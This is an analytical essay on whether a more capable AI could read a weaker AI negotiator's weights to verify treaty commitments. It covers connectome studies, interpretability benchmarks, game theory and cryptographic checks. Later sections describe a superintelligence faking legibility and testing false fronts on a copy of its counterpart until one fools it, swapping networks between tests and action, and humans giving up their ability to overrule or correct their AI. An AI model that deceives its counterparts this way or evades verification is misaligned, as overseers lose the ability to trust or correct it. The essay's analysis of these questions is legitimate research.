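*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives reason to doubt that a stronger system would find a weaker one easy to read. It considers a central arbitrator, with far more computing power than its subjects, that would verify commitments between AIs unable to read each other. It questions how much more intelligent the arbitrator would have to be, since no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its neural connections. After years of work, researchers still don't really understand *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The essay concludes that an arbitrator would probably have to judge honesty partly from an AI's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

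Biologists have had a map of the worm's neural connections, called a connectome, since 1986. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton published the results of stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time and recording how the others responded. The results covered 23,433 pairs of neurons (Zanichelli, Schons et al., *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the group averaged the responses of 113 genetically identical worms, and a model trained to predict them from the connectome could not reproduce the flow of signals. Neurons often responded even when they had no connection to the stimulated cell, probably because signalling molecules had drifted between them.

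Leifer and colleagues later did much better by fitting a model to the recordings that allowed connections only where the connectome has them. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* reports that, in worms not used for fitting, the model's agreement with the measured responses was 92% as high as the agreement between measurements from different worms. Models with a shuffled connectome did much worse, and adding connections that the worm doesn't have did not help. The wiring matters, but the model had to learn the strength of each connection from recordings.

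Forecasts of activity and behaviour are more limited. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models, trained on recordings from 284 worms, that use a worm's past neural activity, not its wiring, to predict its later activity accurately for up to about 20 seconds. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates about 15 neurons that control crawling, and also uses recordings to set its parameters. It reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forward and reversing, which is easier than predicting when a particular worm will turn around.

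The most impressive result from wiring alone comes from the fruit fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned one fly's connectome into a simulation of 172,433 neurons, taking every parameter from an earlier model and adjusting none. They tested 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour, such as the one that extends the fly's mouthparts in response to sugar, and seven met criteria written in advance. Signals generally got through when a pathway supplied at least 2% of its target's input.

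Minnick and colleagues also connected the network to a simulated body and placed it in arenas with 32 sources of odour.

| Simulated fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 95% |
| Same number and type of connections per neuron, with partners shuffled | 18% |
| Original leg commands replayed without the senses | 2% |

This is a striking success for an untrained network, but the wiring supplied the preference for approach over avoidance, while a hand-written rule turned the body towards or away from the smell. A typical odour also activated 68% of the cells in the network's centre for learning about smells, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly.

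Lifelike behaviour alone would have been weak evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the translator, and they argue that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well as the worm's. A reader of the representative could fool itself in the same way by building a convincing imitation whose accuracy comes from general knowledge about negotiators rather than from these particular weights. A good way to check is to shuffle the weights, as Minnick and colleagues shuffled the wiring.

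### What a wiring map leaves out

Connectomes record which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not exactly how strongly or how each neuron responds. The six-weight network shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader knows its connections and whether each one raises or lowers activity, but has only unknown positive numbers p, q, r and s for the strengths in the first layer:

h₁ = max(0, pa − qb)

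h₂ = max(0, −ra + sb)

y = h₁ − h₂

This is enough to determine part of the policy. If the superintelligence has not bound itself (a = 0), then y = −sb, which is never above zero, so the network defects whatever the strengths are. If it has bound itself and has a clean record (a = 1, b = 0), then y = p and the network cooperates.

But the wiring doesn't determine how many breaches the network tolerates. With a = 1, the network switches to defection at b = (p + r)/(q + s), as long as ps is at least qr. With the true strengths (p = 2, q = 1, r = 1, s = 3), it switches at 0.75. If all four strengths were 1, it would cooperate until b reached its maximum of 1. If only s were changed, to 10, it would defect from b = 0.27. One measurement of the real network would show where it switches, much as recordings supplied the missing strengths in the worm.

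*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* studies the same problem with pairs of artificial networks that have identical connections but different neuron properties. The connections alone often do not determine how the network behaves over time.

Sometimes a connection is missing from the connectome altogether. In the fly simulation, the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off couldn't activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because the connectome doesn't record the electrical link between them that real flies have. The signal got through once Minnick and colleagues added the link by hand.

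The representative's weights contain all of this. A reader that also knows the network's design can run a copy that performs exactly the same calculations as the original, and can restart that copy any number of times. Neuroscientists have neither advantage. Their difficulties with the worm therefore mostly reflect missing data, and the salamander comparison is weak evidence about whether a far more intelligent reader could understand a network when it has every number in it.

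Small language models make a better comparison. Humans have all the weights of GPT-2 small and are better than it at almost everything, but the decompositions by Bushnaq, Cao and their colleagues still don't fully explain models this small. So a network isn't necessarily easy to read for someone who is more capable than it and has its weights. The comparison still understates what a superintelligence could do, because humans read slowly and can keep only a few numbers in mind. At one weight per second, a person would need more than two years without a break to read the 67-million-weight model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. Even if computers do the arithmetic, a person still has to absorb the results.

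### Do abler models read better?

Goworek and colleagues gave language models of different generations the weights of small game-playing networks and asked them to work out the game. Because the models attempted the same task, their results can be compared to see how much ability matters.

| Reader | Networks named correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mostly guessed, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 |
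| Claude Opus 5 | 28 of 29 |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 11 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 |

Newer models were much better at naming the game, and the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 took less than a year. But naming the game mostly requires recognising a layout, and even Astra mostly failed to work out what the actions do in unfamiliar games. Astra can do research-level mathematics, while the networks could only play one small game, which suggests that a large gap in ability isn't enough to make a network easy to read. However, Astra had to work without tools, and Liu and Yang found that running code helped it a great deal with other networks.

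Marasini and colleagues compared three Claude models of increasing size at reading networks and at writing them from scratch.

| Model | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 | 0.369 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 | 0.569 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 0.829 |

Writing scores more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest, while reading scores rose by about a tenth. Each task was run only twice, so the small differences in reading may be chance. The modest reading gain from Haiku to Opus isn't due to the test being too easy, since GPT-6.1-sol scored higher, at 0.928.

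Girish Kumar and Najan isolated the effect of computing power. They gave readers networks with four inputs, eight neurons and three possible answers. They then rewired each network's output layer so that its usual summary statistics stayed the same but its answers changed. A reader that relies on those statistics should keep giving the old answers, while one that calculates the network's output should give the new ones.

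Without room to reason, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 29.7% on the original networks, about the same as the 29.2% it scored without seeing the weights. On a later set of networks, where a statistical shortcut would have worked before the rewiring, it could reason at length. It gave the new answer for 90.6% of the inputs affected by the rewiring and the old answer for 1.0%. With the same knowledge, the model went from ignoring the weights to following them once it could do more computation.

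This is still running a network by hand, and it takes more work as the network grows. A stronger model answered perfectly on networks of 67 to 4,099 weights. Girish Kumar and Najan requested it as GPT-6.1 Sol but could not verify its identity. By the trend they measured, its replies grew about 22-fold in length as the networks grew 61-fold.

### Does a network know itself best?

If greater ability made prediction easy, a strong model should predict a weaker one better than the weaker one predicts itself. In 2024 Binder and co-authors trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the first model was more accurate, which suggests that it had information about itself that its behaviour didn't reveal.

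Similarity is a simpler explanation for a model's advantage in predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were. Every model is most similar to itself, and the researchers found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what similarity explained. The paper still attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned concepts, but agrees that it doesn't show a model observing its own reasoning.

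Results since then have been mixed. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models judge the temperature at which a model had written a sentence. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a more favourable experiment, in which researchers trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen priorities. The models could report these priorities in a separate conversation. Untrained models' guesses barely correlated with the priorities (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't explain the trained models' reports. But the training might also have taught the models a fact about themselves, and they could have recalled it without examining how they decide.

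This suggests that the superintelligence may gain more from being similar to the representative than from being more capable. It can have both advantages, because it can train its copy of the representative to act as an interpreter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that interpreters made from the model under study usually work better than those made from other models.

But the interpreter may be least reliable where the bargain most depends on it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* mentions a test by Laine and colleagues in which models had to predict which of two equally applicable decision rules they would follow. All the models did only slightly better than chance. A representative asked whether it would treat a late delivery as a breach or an accident might be in the same position, and even its sincere answer would then be little better than a guess.

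### Order inside the network

A weaker system can read a stronger system's network when the network has an orderly structure. GPT-5.6 Sol's own Breakout networks score about 15 points, while Astra's usually score over 500. Yet when Goworek and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the weights of a network that Astra had built from a few clean switches, it translated them into a program that made the same move as the network in every state they tested.

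The quality of a network's play made no difference either. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also translated three weaker Breakout networks, written by Opus 5.5 itself (which scored 336), GPT-5.6 Sol (14) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1). The translations reproduced the networks' choices exactly, including the bad ones. This weakens the worry that a less capable agent's mistakes must be hard to predict, because mistakes that follow from a clear plan are as easy to read as the rest of the plan.

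In a parallel from biology, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* that predicting activity from a connectome is more likely to work when each neuron has few connections.

A weaker system may still be hard for a stronger one to read if its commitments follow no pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to break a treaty, and the representative either retaliates or doesn't for each. If it retaliates whenever the damage exceeds some amount, one number describes its policy. If training has left it with 1,000 unrelated answers, the reader needs all of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one list in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description that short, however intelligent the reader is.

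A superintelligence could easily memorise 1,000 answers, but the treaty might be broken in several ways at once, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten breaches from 1,000. A trillion weights of 16 bits each hold only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few for a separate answer to every combination, so the answers must follow from something more compact. Something compact may still be hard to read, as the small networks that contain logic puzzles show. An orderly network must also have parts that the reader can examine separately.

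*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* doubts that a capable agent could be divided so neatly. It argues that in a complex world, an agent could use trustworthy-looking modules in underhanded ways, and what one part does would depend on the rest. The Breakout networks have one simple task, so they aren't evidence against this objection.

The gap in ability seems to matter most when a reader lacks basic skill or enough computation, as Opus 4.5 and the Qwen model without reasoning did. Once a reader has both, the difficulty appears to depend more on how orderly the weaker system is. A superintelligence could probably predict even a messy representative's usual answers by running its copy of the representative. Ruling out rare exceptions would be much harder without an orderly structure, and the superintelligence's greater ability would do little to guarantee success.

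This gives the builders some influence, because they can try to make the representative orderly even though they can't control how intelligent the superintelligence is. According to the essay, AIs might likewise rebuild themselves to be easier to read if being trusted brings enough gains from trade. It also notes that an AI could exploit a loophole by secretly changing something relevant in its surroundings before it rebuilds itself. Similarly, the builders of a perfectly readable representative could have a second machine ready to strike, and the superintelligence would find no trace of it in the representative's weights.

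## When only one side can read the other

Even a superintelligence that reads the representative perfectly may have no reason to cooperate with it. The representative promises to cooperate if the superintelligence does, but it can't read the superintelligence, so it has to guess whether the superintelligence will cooperate. If it guesses correctly with probability q, the superintelligence expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting.

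| Accuracy of the guess, q | Superintelligence cooperates | Superintelligence defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

At q = 0.5 the guess is no better than a coin toss, and the superintelligence defects. The two columns are equal at q = 5/7, the threshold that applies to the reader's own predictions. The superintelligence still defects if it can foresee the guess, because defecting gets it 5 instead of 3 when the representative will guess "cooperate", and 1 instead of 0 when the representative will guess "defect". The representative should therefore ignore its own guesses and defect, which leaves both with 1.

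So being readable is not enough. The representative also needs a way to make its action depend on what the superintelligence actually does.

### Letting the unreadable side go first

The representative doesn't need to read the superintelligence's mind if it can watch what the superintelligence does. Suppose the superintelligence dismantles its weapons first, and the representative inspects the wreckage before dismantling its own. The representative could then get 5 by striking instead of 3 by keeping its word. The superintelligence goes first only because it has read the representative's weights and seen that it won't strike. The deal fails in the opposite order, because a representative that disarmed first couldn't know whether the superintelligence would disarm too.

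Inspections can miss things, such as a hidden weapons store. Splitting the deal into stages makes this less of a problem, because a cheat who gets caught also loses all the later stages. Suppose each stage has the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the representative catches cheating with probability d before it responds. It never raises a false alarm, and once it has caught the superintelligence cheating, both sides defect in every remaining stage. With m stages left, including the current one, the superintelligence gets 3m by complying throughout. If it cheats once, it gets m if caught and 5 + 3(m − 1) if not. Complying is better if

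3m > dm + (1 − d)(3m + 2)

which simplifies to d > 1/(m + 1). In a deal with a single stage, the representative has to catch more than half of all cheating. With ten stages left, it only has to catch about 9%.

The last stage is the weak point because the superintelligence has no later stages to lose by cheating. If d is 0.4, it complies in the first nine stages and cheats in the tenth. The representative still gets 27.4 on average, compared with 10 from ten stages of mutual defection, so it may accept this. Alternatively, the stages could shrink. If each stage settles a tenth of what remains, the amount still to come is always nine times the amount being settled, and catching slightly more than one cheat in eleven is always enough to deter cheating. After 44 such stages, 99% of the deal is done.

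Dividing a treaty into stages is dangerous if the stakes grow from one stage to the next. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do when the stakes are high. It adds that at high enough stakes, one side may be able to wipe out the other and so have no later dealings with it. If the superintelligence can win a war in one move, the stages don't protect the representative.

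### When the better predictor loses

Greater foresight can be a handicap. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is powerful enough to work out, before choosing, whether the predictor has put the $1 million in the first box. It reasons that the million is either there or not, so it also takes the second box, which holds $1,000. The predictor is weaker, but it can foresee this simple argument, so it leaves the first box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. This is the "agent simulates predictor" problem, which *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* credits to Gary Drescher.

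The post analyzes two versions in which both sides search for proofs. In the first, the agent has more computing power but weaker axioms than the predictor. It can calculate what the predictor will conclude, but it can't prove that the predictor's conclusions are true. It therefore treats the prediction as fixed, takes both boxes and finds the first one empty. In the second, the agent has less computing power but stronger axioms, and it can prove that the predictor never proves anything false. It concludes that the first box is full exactly if it takes only that box, so it does that and gets the million. The agent with less computing power does better because it has grounds for trusting the predictor.

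In the bargain, the superintelligence is the agent and the representative is the weaker predictor. A superintelligence that can calculate the representative's guess may treat that guess as fixed and defect. If the representative can foresee this, it will defect too.

In a different game, the weaker side can come out ahead. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the game from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the machine can predict people perfectly, so the human writes 9. The machine foresees this and writes 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing.

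The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. In a smaller version of the game, the numbers can add up to at most 3. Writing 1 guarantees the human $1, while writing 2 pays $2 if the machine predicts it and nothing if it doesn't. Writing 2 pays more on average as long as the machine is right more than half the time.

Being predictable therefore helps when the other side's best reply to firmness is to give way. In Chicken, two cars race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One commenter on the post observes that a rock on the accelerator would beat any driver at this game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, firmness achieves nothing, because the best reply to a player who is certain to defect is to defect too. A bargain over resources resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma when the two sides are deciding whether to fight, and the number game when they are deciding who gets how much.

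The superintelligence could protect itself by sometimes refusing. If it accepts a demand for $9 with a probability just below 5/9, demanding $9 yields slightly less than $5 on average, so asking for $5 is better. But this only deters a representative that knows about the policy, so here the superintelligence would be worse off if it were unreadable.

### Demands made to measure

When the two sides divide resources, the representative can gain or lose by being readable, depending on how firm it is. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and a war would leave each side with 20. The superintelligence makes one offer, and the representative accepts if the offer meets its minimum.

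Without access to the weights, suppose the superintelligence thinks that the minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 80. If it offers x, the representative accepts with probability (x − 20)/60, so the superintelligence expects:

20 + (x − 20)(80 − x)/60

This is highest at x = 50, so it offers half. If it can read the weights, it offers exactly the minimum.

| Representative's minimum | It gets, if unreadable | It gets, if readable |
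|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 (war) | 60 |
| 75 | 20 (war) | 75 |

When the superintelligence can read a representative's weights, a representative that yields loses half its share, while one that holds firm avoids a war and gets everything it insisted on. Its builders therefore have a strong reason to set a high minimum for what it will accept before they hand over the weights.

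The superintelligence can anticipate this and, before it reads anything, commit to offering no more than 30. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents who care only about consequences want to commit as early as possible, because whoever learns of a commitment afterwards will adapt to it. "Early" refers to what each side knows when it commits, so a superintelligence that commits after a thousand years of thought is still early if it has not yet looked at the representative.

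Committing in a hurry makes mistakes more likely. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use slightly different definitions of a fair share. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to all-out war. Kokotajlo thinks that such disasters are not the default outcome, but that the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

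Renegotiation programs, which replace a wasteful outcome with one that both sides prefer, could limit the damage. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. They agree instead to hold a lottery in which each side has the same chance of winning as it would in the war. However, the post's guarantee assumes that both sides choose their programs independently, which isn't true if a superintelligence reads a representative's program before choosing its own. It also assumes that each side's commitments are fully credible to the other, which isn't true if the representative can't check the superintelligence's program.

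### A deposit and a simple machine

If the representative can't understand the superintelligence, it may still be able to understand a simple machine to which the superintelligence has given some power. Suppose the superintelligence places a deposit worth B in a machine that returns it after cooperation and destroys it after defection. Defecting then brings the superintelligence 5 − B against a cooperator and 1 − B against a defector. If B is above 2, the superintelligence does better by cooperating whatever the representative does. The representative only has to check the machine and the deposit instead of guessing what the superintelligence will do. The superintelligence can read the representative's weights to check that it will then cooperate.

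If the machine detects only half of all defections, the deposit has to be above 4, because a defector loses only half of it on average. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives other reasons to doubt such devices. It cites a Soviet nuclear control system that sensor readings alone could trigger, and notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to mistaken near-launches. A simple machine also can't represent most of the contracts that two parties might want. The essay suggests that simple devices suit destructive threats better than complicated trades.

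The superintelligence could also get around the device by breaking the treaty in a way that the sensors don't measure, or by winning the war and taking the deposit back. To prevent the second, the device would have to destroy the deposit before the superintelligence could seize it. The representative's side should probably build the device and the superintelligence should inspect it, since the stronger party is less likely to miss a hidden flaw.

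### Networks built to be read

If both sides could read a neural network, it could judge a more complicated treaty than a simple machine can. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report an attempt at OpenAI to train readable networks. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

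The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. One model's circuit for closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the quoted text.

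A second circuit is more relevant to the bargain, because reading it revealed how the model would fail on unfamiliar inputs. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A superintelligence would want to examine the representative's mechanism in the same way, to predict the circumstances in which it would break a promise.

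Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. If training an ordinary representative cost $1 billion, training an equally capable sparse one might cost $100 billion or more. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge a year later. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed made the models more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to become as efficient as ordinary ones. In a comment on leogao's forum post about the work, Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

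Later work suggests that most of a sparse network is still unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from a network and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and they tested the rules on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. At least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model therefore lack a reliable short rule, and any of them might contribute to an exception.

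A small circuit can also be misleading. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated the search for circuits on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders, so the right pronoun could be found either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first rule. But many of the extracted circuits used the second rule and were almost always wrong on these sentences. The method even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsensical task in which male names call for "is" and female names for "when". The post attributes these failures to the method of extracting circuits, not to sparse training itself. A superintelligence could avoid the error by checking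 each circuit against its copy of the representative, if it thought to test sentences on which the two differ.

Another approach makes only part of the network readable, which takes much less computing power. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with 8 billion weights. A layer just before the output represents concepts people can understand, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each possible next word is the exact sum of contributions from these concepts plus a remainder. The layer accounts for 4% of the weights. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

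Madsen and colleagues also found that the concepts became easier to separate as their models grew, which is encouraging because sparse training scales badly. But the concept layer receives its input from an ordinary network, so a reader might see that "broken treaty" contributed to a decision to retaliate without seeing why the network concluded that someone had broken the treaty.

All these methods make a network easier to read only if the builders apply them to it. If they apply them only to the representative, the reading is still one-sided. For the representative to read the superintelligence, the superintelligence would have to become sparse too, or hand the decision to a sparse network, and it may be unwilling to use hundreds of times more compute for its own thinking.

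### A shared arbitrator or successor

The two sides could instead build a third system to read them both. One candidate is the powerful arbitrator imagined in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. It would have no goals of its own and would not need to punish anyone. Unlike the representative, it might be able to read the superintelligence.

The arbitrator must use fewer resources than the deal is worth. With the usual payoffs, peace gains each side 2, so an arbitrator that used up more than 4 would leave the two sides together worse off than mutual defection. It would also have to keep growing as the superintelligence improved itself. Even far more computing power may not be enough, as the essay's comparison with the salamander suggests.

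The more serious problem is who builds the arbitrator. According to the essay, several agents of similar ability should be able to watch one another closely enough to stop any of them from secretly biasing it. Here one builder is a superintelligence and the other, the representative, is far weaker. The superintelligence could hide a flaw that the representative would never find, and the representative would then trust an arbitrator that favors its opponent.

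The essay also describes a less demanding arrangement that relies on a trusted go-between. If A can read B because they share many components, and B knows C from a long shared history, A and C can make agreements through B. The representative might find such a go-between among AIs of intermediate ability, but one that can understand the superintelligence may also be able to make a private deal with it.

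A joint successor would go further than an arbitrator. Both sides would transfer their resources to this AI, which would pursue a mixture of their goals, and neither side would then have to predict the other's behaviour. DiGiovanni lists the written specification for such an AI among the things AIs might bargain over.

A small difference in how the specification combines the two sides' goals can completely change how the successor divides resources. Suppose there are 100 units of a resource, each side values every unit equally, and the superintelligence's share is x. If the successor maximises the weighted sum 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), the superintelligence gets all 100 units. If it maximises the product x(100 − x), each side gets 50. The representative would therefore have to confirm that the successor's trained weights implement the agreed version, which means reading a network that may be far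 more capable than the representative. The transfer of resources to the successor is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side would like the other to hand over its resources while it keeps some back. Transferring them in stages would help here too.

### Real and apparent legibility

Soares points out that an AI that would keep its side of a bargain has a strong incentive to be legible, because otherwise it gets no deal. But it has an even stronger incentive to appear legible while planning to break its word. With the usual payoffs, a sincere superintelligence gets 3, while one that fakes sincerity gets 5 if the representative believes it and 1 if not. Faking is therefore better unless the representative detects it at least half the time.

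One-sided reading makes it much harder for the representative to predict the superintelligence, because the superintelligence can practise on its copy of the representative. Suppose any given false front has a 1% chance of convincing the copy. With 300 different attempts, the superintelligence has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then show to the real representative. Its skill at reading can therefore lower the representative's accuracy q.

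The representative could respond by keeping part of its inspection plan out of its weights. For example, its builders could prepare many tests and choose some at random on the day, so that a superintelligence faking its intentions would have to be ready to pass all of them. The representative could also rely more on irreversible actions than on explanations, since destroyed weapons stay destroyed whatever the superintelligence's motives were.

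An explanation can be misleading without anyone intending it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, notes that a simplified stand-in for part of a network may produce the same outputs by a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small artificial network whose workings were known. The stand-ins were transcoders whose features write to all later layers, and they replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of direct links. The resulting explanation matched the network's behaviour but not its mechanism. For example, the representative might first decide whether a delay was deliberate and then whether to retaliate. If every familiar delay was deliberate, an explanation that linked delays directly to retaliation could predict all of those cases and still fail on the first accidental delay.

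### Are these the weights that will act?

Reading an AI's weights helps the superintelligence predict what the AI will do only if the network it reads is the one that will act. The first safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so if the builders publish it in advance, the superintelligence can confirm that its copy matches the published version. A matching fingerprint doesn't show which network controls the weapons. The superintelligence could send test inputs to the controlling machine and compare its answers with the copy's, but the machine might run the published network during tests and another one during a war.

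A stricter design would have the weapons obey a command only if it came with a cryptographic proof that the published network had produced it. Such proofs take much more computation than running the network. The superintelligence would also have to inspect the weapons to make sure they check the proof and have no second control line. Humans may not want to give it that access.

Even if the right network is in control today, its builders could retrain it or switch it off tomorrow. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that an agent could commit to using a particular network, for example through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. This could work for assets that exist only in the record, such as digital money, but a blockchain can't stop someone from cutting a cable to a missile silo.

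To make a credible promise, the humans therefore have to give up the ability to overrule their representative, at least until the deal is complete. They would also be unable to correct it if they had made a mistake in training it. Dividing the deal into short stages would reduce this risk, since they could lock the network for one stage at a time, but the superintelligence would have to check the network again before each stage.

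The more the superintelligence would lose if betrayed, the surer it must be that the weights it has read are the ones that will act. Suppose it goes first, and there is a probability r that they are. If they are, the representative keeps its promise. If they aren't, some other network defects. Cooperating brings the superintelligence 3r on average and defecting brings 1, so it should cooperate if r is above one third. If betrayal meant its destruction, with a payoff of −100 instead of 0, r would have to be above 101/103, or about 98%.
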